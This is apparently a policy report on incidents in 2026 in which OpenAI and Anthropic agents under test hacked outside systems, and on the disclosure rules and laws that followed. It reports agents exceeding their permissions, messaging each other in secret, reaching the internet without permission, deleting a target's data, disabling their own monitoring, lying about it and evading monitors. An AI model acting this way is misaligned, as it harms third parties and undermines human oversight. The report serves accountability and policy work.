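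OpenAI had missed better opportunities. In late May, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about one of the hacking tests, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. The security team repaired it and removed the agents' access, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders who handled that outage did not know about the agents' messages or did not grasp their significance. This is the problem of many hands again, because different people had seen different warning signs and nobody had the job of putting them together.

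The company also had automated monitors that might have prevented the breach. It was already using them to read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

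OpenAI issued its first statement promptly but gave few details. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the statement left out what data the models had accessed and for how long. The full report came 36 days later, on 26 August, and disclosed that the models had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

The Medicare intrusion happened three weeks before the one at Hugging Face. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked a public model's usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. The portal is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and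 texts, which a minister tabled in parliament after a senator requested them.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, but told no one in Australia for another 29 days. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public, describing a "security vulnerability" and offering a briefing. Services Australia staff first read the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and told the prime minister's office on 19 September. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute also first heard that day.

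Researchers often report flaws to an inbox like this, but in this case OpenAI's own model had used the flaw to enter a government system. Although OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, a company that has broken into an agency's computers, even by accident, should telephone someone senior.

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice on the risks of AI agents, prompted by the Hugging Face breach. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier, but no one in the government heard about it until almost seven weeks after the advice came out.

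### What Anthropic found in its old tests

Anthropic started searching the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

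Anthropic went from discovery to publication in six days, which is fast, but its search of 141,006 test runs missed a fourth intrusion. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, which was going to investigate the first three. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic released the finished model in February, so whoever approved the release did not know about the break-in, even though it was already in the company's records.

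An outside company, Irregular, had built all the tests. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the test machines were connected, and neither company knew. Each could have checked the connection or read the logs more closely. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the right response when several parties contributed to a failure and it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, but a company that takes responsibility voluntarily can also decide how much to take.

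Anthropic later changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. In September it judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted clear evidence that they were on the real internet. It had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic also disclosed in September that one model had deleted some of its target's records, which the July report had not mentioned. These corrections do not justify slower reporting, because the affected organisations needed a warning in July and Anthropic could correct the explanation later.

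### A tip about a murder

The false tip did the least damage. Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July, this led it to send the Philadelphia police false information about an unsolved killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model did not need to break in, because the site accepts tips from the public.

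The tip was marked as spam, and *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that it did not seem to have diverted police resources. But Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

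Anthropic mainly monitored for hacking and escapes from test environments. A model filling in a public form looks much more like ordinary work, so a search for break-ins could easily miss it.

### Who found the cases, and where did the time go?

The developer found six of the seven cases. Hugging Face is the only affected party known to have noticed an intrusion before the developer told it. No government or outside evaluator found any of the seven, although METR's investigation led indirectly to the fourth Claude intrusion.

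Most of the delay came before the companies knew. In the Medicare case, OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 of the 83 days to notice the intrusion. Anthropic learned of the false tip after 18 September, so it had known for less than three weeks when it told the police. A rule requiring companies to report within, say, three days of discovery would have moved the Medicare warning up to about 15 August, still 57 days after the intrusion. Reporting rules therefore need to come with a duty to keep records and search them promptly.

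The searches depended on luck. Anthropic began looking because OpenAI had publicly disclosed an intrusion, which OpenAI did because Hugging Face and an internal alarm had exposed it. That intrusion was unusually conspicuous. If the models had been harder to detect at Hugging Face, the January and April cases might still be unnoticed in Anthropic's records.

### Did any test predict this?

Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. It had described milder recklessness in system cards, but it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was a simulation and signs that it was real. After the incidents it built such an exercise, which readily produced the behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of the runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent.

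OpenAI's records also contained a warning. When the company later reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, it found that attempts to probe its own infrastructure had become more common during one training run, but nobody had been measuring how often they occurred at the time.

Capability evaluations could not have filled this gap, because they measure whether a model can break into a network when told to. Both companies already knew their models were good at hacking, but not how readily the models would attack targets nobody had approved. The safety frameworks set thresholds mostly for ability, so a model could stay below every threshold for hacking skill and still attack a poorly protected company. Claude used only basic techniques in the three cases Anthropic disclosed in July.

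The tests also created some of the danger, because a model tested without its safeguards is harmless only if it can't get out of the test environment. Six of the seven cases happened during the companies' own testing or research, before any customer was involved, and the seventh involved an exercise with live web pages. A review held just before release would have come too late for all of them.

### Australia's response

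Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare intrusion in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the intrusion (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

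The government also ordered a rapid review of its laws and procedures. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations but initially withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The full text, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, concludes that both the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate, though the company was constructive afterwards. It also criticises the government, whose procedures suited deliberate attacks but were not designed for this kind of incident.

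Its main recommendations are softer than some headlines suggested: the government should "consider" requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. It will also look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such laws usually make a company liable for not taking reasonable steps to prevent a wrong, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter the portal. Information Age expects the government to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

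The review has two weaknesses. Services Australia, which had left OpenAI's email unread for a day and a half, took part in a review of its own conduct. The review also recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research in Australia so that the government has more influence over them. That may work, but a government competing for a company's investment may be slower to punish it.

Even so, Australia came closer than anyone else to holding a developer to account. Its prime minister questioned the chief executive, officials judged the company's conduct, and a senator obtained documents that show who knew what. The process lacked only a penalty, and no authority in any country appears to have fined or charged OpenAI or Anthropic over the seven cases. The other affected parties, including the organisations that Claude broke into, had less power than a national government. Anthropic has not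 named those organisations, partly to protect them.

### The companies' side

OpenAI and Anthropic have a good case that they did more than they had to. Most of the affected organisations would probably never have learned what happened if the two companies had not searched their own records and told them. Both companies also published far more than notification required. OpenAI released a detailed technical report that included the warnings it had missed, and Anthropic published the transcript of the case it considered most worrying. Both arranged for outside investigators to examine the models' behaviour.

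Most of the effects were judged to be small, and the evidence mostly supports that. OpenAI found no loss of customer data, and Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare intrusion minor. In the Claude cases, the worst known effect was that the model accessed a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and deleted some of it. But in nearly every case, the party that caused the damage was also the one that measured it. The Australian review considered the Medicare intrusion important less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's readiness.

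Both companies changed their safety procedures. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models in all training and testing that involves tools. When a severe alert comes in, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff must now justify continuing, whereas in June they had let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also set requirements for outside companies that test its models without safeguards. OpenAI's pause in September, after another model gained limited internet access, suggests that its first fixes were not enough.

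### How many cases remain unreported?

The disclosed cases can't establish who was told when AI agents broke into outside systems, because they include only incidents that somebody looked for, recognised and decided to publish. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The models might have behaved unusually badly in those months, or OpenAI might have searched those months hardest.

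Anthropic's second search was much wider than its first, covering about 481 million records. A simple scan selected 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for a Claude model to read. The search found the four known intrusions and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring about Anthropic, but it depends on the records being complete and the Claude model being hard to deceive. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old incidents, they missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat its targets as simulated. In October OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring, including one that then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

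A developer that keeps poor records, or never searches them, will have nothing to disclose and will look safer than OpenAI or Anthropic. The public counts therefore can't be used to rank companies, and a penalty based only on the number of disclosed cases would discourage companies from searching. Punishing a company for failing to search, or for not disclosing what it found, would make more sense.

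METR's investigation of the four Claude intrusions may provide a partial check. Anthropic agreed to let METR see records from outside the incident periods and to let its employees share confidential information with METR. The initial agreement covers one company, runs for eight weeks, and can be extended only if both sides consent.

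## Which laws make monitoring a duty?

No American law in force gives an outside evaluator the right to see a frontier developer's records, so METR can extend its investigation of the Claude intrusions only if Anthropic agrees. The European Commission, by contrast, has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information about a powerful model, test it and fine its developer. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no such law, although its members had proposed three fairly strong bills by early December 2026.

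### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. With 10,000 chips each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, training would pass that threshold in about 29 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and can then argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of users.

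A developer can calculate this figure before training begins, when there is no model to test. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations. The figure works reasonably well for deciding which models need testing, provided the Commission uses its power to add models the figure misses.

Developers of these models must evaluate each one with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

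Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that sets out the duties in more detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has the same four duties but must find another way to convince the AI Office that it is meeting them. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

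Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. The last of these brings back something close to persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its own framework in April 2025. Signatories must also send the AI Office their framework and a report on each new model, and must normally bring in independent evaluators. They don't have to publish either document in full, which may explain why Mistral, a signatory, still had no public framework in July 2026.

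The Code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

If a developer's documents don't settle a question, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model through an online interface, or to its source code. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can restrict or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can incur it just by refusing access. These powers therefore complete all the parts of Bovens's definition of accountability.

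However, the Act covers only models that a developer places on the European market. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so that model was probably outside the Act. The AI Office could also do little about a model used only by its developer's staff in California.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* contrasts that bill's kill switch requirement and strict liability, which applies even without proof of carelessness, with SB 53's "transparency-first approach".

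A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If the company makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes what outside evaluators did. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. This is one of the law's most useful provisions, since few outsiders see the models a company uses internally.

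The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) does not prescribe any tests or require companies to give outsiders access. Its findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act mostly follows California's law, drops the ban, and caps fines at $3 million. It is stricter than California's law on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. A new office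 in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules.

In early July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law and the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act. At Larkfield, an auditor should have discovered that the hacking filter did not cover business customers, if Larkfield had promised that coverage in its framework. But the audits don't start until January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The maximum fines match New York's.

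| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must measure | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | As in California |
| Who sets the capability threshold | The developer, but the AI Office can object | The developer | The developer |
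| Who may look inside | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can investigate | As in California |
| Who must hear of an incident | The AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The new state office, within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

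For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes. A fine that small won't change the decision of an executive who expects a month's delay to cost hundreds of millions, though it can still embarrass the company or worry its customers.

### Which incidents and which employees do the laws cover?

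California's deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which the law defines narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, if the deception clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

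Most of the 2026 intrusions would probably not have met this definition. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, for example. Even the criminals' use of Larkfield's model to attack a hospital might not count, unless the attack harmed dozens of patients. When the law does apply, the report goes to a California agency, which has no duty to call a hospital or a foreign government.

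A federal bill from July 2026 had a better definition. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights, without requiring an injury. A regulator learns more from near misses than from disasters, because near misses are much more common and come earlier.

Laws can also protect insiders who report a danger. SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. In the EU, general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, so staff there must rely on the state's general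 labour law.

California's SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, but not to outside evaluators. It might not have helped Tomek Korbak, even if OpenAI did dismiss him over how he communicated with METR. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a problem may also be unprotected. Extending protection to all staff, and to good-faith conversations with an evaluator the company invited, would place very little burden on developers.

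### Companies still write the thresholds

None of the three state laws specifies how good a model must be at hacking before its developer has to take precautions. Each company describes its own thresholds, and the state holds the company to them. The European Code also lets signatories define the risks they will accept, although the AI Office can challenge the definitions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on regulation that focuses on "implementing and publishing safety frameworks".

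Larkfield's model succeeded in 55 percent of attempts, above the company's threshold of 50 percent, so California could have fined Larkfield if it had skipped the safeguards its framework required. If the threshold had been 80 percent, skipping them would not have been a violation, although the model would have been just as dangerous to a hospital. A careful company that sets a low threshold therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one. The company can also raise its threshold later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons in time.

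One argument for this design is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency to build evidence for later regulation. Tests also go out of date quickly. If legislators had chosen a set of hacking tasks in 2024, the best models would probably now pass all of them, and the law would no longer distinguish between those models. The design also improves on the Seoul commitments by making it illegal for a company to ignore its framework.

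Many campaigners think this is far too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations argued in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. They based this partly on the summer's incidents and companies' record on their own promises. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds only "partial or vague alignment" between SB 53 and ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability. It also questions whether a law based on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risks.

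The campaigners have the better argument on thresholds. Writing technical tests into a statute is a bad idea, but a regulator could set a minimum and revise it every few months. Companies could then go beyond the minimum and choose their own methods. The July version of the FRONTIER Act moved in this direction by giving the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' frameworks.

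### Has anyone enforced these laws?

The best-known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the watchdog The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation, saying the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

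No public prosecution or fine appears to have followed. An attorney general who took up such a case would have to prove what an ambiguous sentence meant, and the main witness would be the company that wrote it. This makes vague frameworks harder to enforce. A regulator that could order a company to clarify its framework in advance would avoid much of this problem.

No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under the other laws either. New York and Illinois can't do so before January. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, and it had promised signatories of the Code a collaborative first year. The absence of fines is therefore weak evidence that companies are complying, or that regulators are timid.

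Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them promote AI research and adoption or work on other parts of the Act. SB 53 gave incident reports to an emergency agency and enforcement to an attorney general who also enforces most of California's other laws, and it created no testing body. The incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported until the agency publishes its first annual summary, due in January 2027 with the companies' names removed.

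### Attempts to override the states

Much of Congress's debate about AI has been over whether to stop states from regulating it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so the administration still needed courts to strike them down or Congress to override them.

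The next attempt was the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it combined federal safety rules with a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws.

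On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress. The bill would still have prevented states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post. Meanwhile, senators from both parties were negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

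Those talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That day, Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a separate AI safety bill, his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The bill would also have needed the agreement of the House and the president to become law. Six companies signed the White House Accord the same day.

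The best reason for a single federal law is that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily follow 50 conflicting sets of rules. One state can also end up making policy for everyone, though voters elsewhere have no say. But the three state laws conflict very little, since Illinois and New York both borrowed heavily from California. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually also meet California's 15-day deadline. Overriding the state laws would make more sense if Congress replaced them with something at least as strong.

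### Three bills in December 2026

By 4 December, three serious bills on frontier AI were under consideration, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who would do the testing and who would set the standard.

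| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests or verifies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety standard | No binding federal standard | The government must approve each advanced model before release | The government sets standards that models must meet |
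| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act leaves companies the most freedom. Under the July version, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains, the government would license private organisations (verifiers) to judge whether a developer's framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if properly followed. A separate auditor would certify that the company was following it. The state laws lack the first check, which is the one that could have caught an 80 percent threshold at Larkfield. How well that check worked would depend a good deal on who chose the verifier.

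According to Hashim and colleagues, Schiff's bill would create a licensing system that formalises the Trump administration's current approach. Executive Order 14409 expressly avoids creating a mandatory licence, so the bill would turn an informal expectation into a legal requirement. This might help developers in one respect, because a written rule would be more predictable than a directive issued with ninety minutes' notice. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

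Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before both internal and public deployment, which no American law now requires. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so an organisation in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer claim for compensation. CAISI could also require companies to stay within set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep meaningful human oversight. At present, Anthropic decides for itself what rate of growth is too fast and whether it has reached that rate.

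Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the government would have emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. That power would start almost at once, but most of the bill, including its main duties, would take effect only 18 months after passage. Some delay is unavoidable because the government would have to hire evaluators, but record-keeping and incident reporting need far less preparation and could start much sooner.

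Government testing could avoid having companies choose their own examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a similar proposal, notes that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also warns that a testing requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". With its current budget of $10 million a year, CAISI could not station a team of well-paid evaluators in every company. If Congress required testing without funding it, developers would face long queues or superficial tests.

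None of the bills is close to becoming law. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress then, which should make it easier to get hearings and votes. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

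Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory government testing before these bills, in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their plan for a programme in the Energy Department, which would have covered developers whose models passed a computing threshold. Their bill did not become law either.

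### Cost, delay, poor tests and China

Opponents of mandatory duties worry first about the cost. Suppose a developer needs 40 people to handle evaluations, audits and reports, at $500,000 each a year. The total of $20 million is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 4 percent for one just above California's revenue cut-off of $500 million. That is a serious burden for the smaller company, and a reason to scale the duties to a company's size and let one report satisfy several regulators. But the largest developers already do much of this work, so cost is a poor reason to exempt them.

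Delay is a harder problem. A 30-day review before public release postpones each launch but does not necessarily make launches less frequent, because engineers can work on the next model in the meantime. The SAFE AI Act would slow development more than a rule that applied only to public releases, because it requires review before internal deployment, and developers use their newest models to build the next ones. Its supporters can reply that several of this year's worst failures began in internal use, and that evaluators already inside a company could start work before training ends.

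Critics are right that the tests are immature, and it would be unfair to ban a product because of one success in ten attempts. But some of the uncertainty is cheap to reduce. A full attempt at a British practice network with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $85, so a hundred attempts would cost $8,500. Companies can also keep complete records, report break-ins and check that a filter is on without having a perfect test. Laws could require those things now and demand stronger evidence before the government blocks a release.

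With the power to block models, an administration could also punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favours. Companies that depend on an official's approval may hesitate to criticise the government. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would reduce these risks, but the present arrangement has few such protections.

Competition with China is probably the most influential objection. If Chinese developers are about four months behind on some hacking tasks, a one-month review uses up a quarter of the time before an open model catches up. That would matter if the review stopped American defenders from using the new model, but a law can give hospitals and power companies early access while testing continues. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow, however, could let a Chinese developer take the lead, so it would be much easier to defend if China accepted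 a similar limit. Testing and reporting do not depend on such an agreement. American laws can also cover Chinese models that companies sell in the United States, although they can't do much about copies already downloaded.

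## What do other industries show about self-regulation?

The US government can test only a few frontier models itself, so any law Congress passes will probably leave much of the checking to the companies or private bodies. Chemicals, aviation, nuclear power and finance have decades of experience with such arrangements. Some worked very well and others failed disastrously, depending largely on what the public authority overseeing the industry could see and do.

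### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The US industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, six codes that all its members had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as a continuing effort to cut waste, but did not specify how much to cut. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. A board member of the association described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

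King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used a federal register in which plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals, and followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least dangerous. They compared each plant's releases with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

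Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and improved more slowly afterwards. The yearly gap was small, about 6 percent of the typical spread between firms, and it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in those ten years. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members.

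A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. One possible reason is that membership made a company look responsible and so reduced the outside pressure on it.

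The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Estimates for the same period range from about 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. Perhaps companies tried harder to prevent explosions because people are much more likely to notice an explosion than a slow leak of solvent.

In response to the early criticism, the trade association said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and required outside verification of a new security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed third-party certification, but Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that it had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports no significant effect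 on accidents either. The certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, and a company can have one and still pollute. The White House Accord's auditors could have the same problem, because they will check only that a developer's controls work.

Researchers could discover this only because the law required members and non-members to report the same emissions. The association's own figures are much less informative. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports a 45 percent fall in sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 but does not compare members with companies outside the programme. Frontier AI has no register of comparable data, so nobody can yet evaluate the Accord as King and Lenox evaluated Responsible Care.

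### Aviation: Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it has never had enough engineers to check each part, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. Under a programme that Congress authorised, Boeing chose employees to judge compliance on the FAA's behalf and continued to pay and manage them. The argument for this is the one Trump made for the Accord, that the people who build a complicated product know it best.

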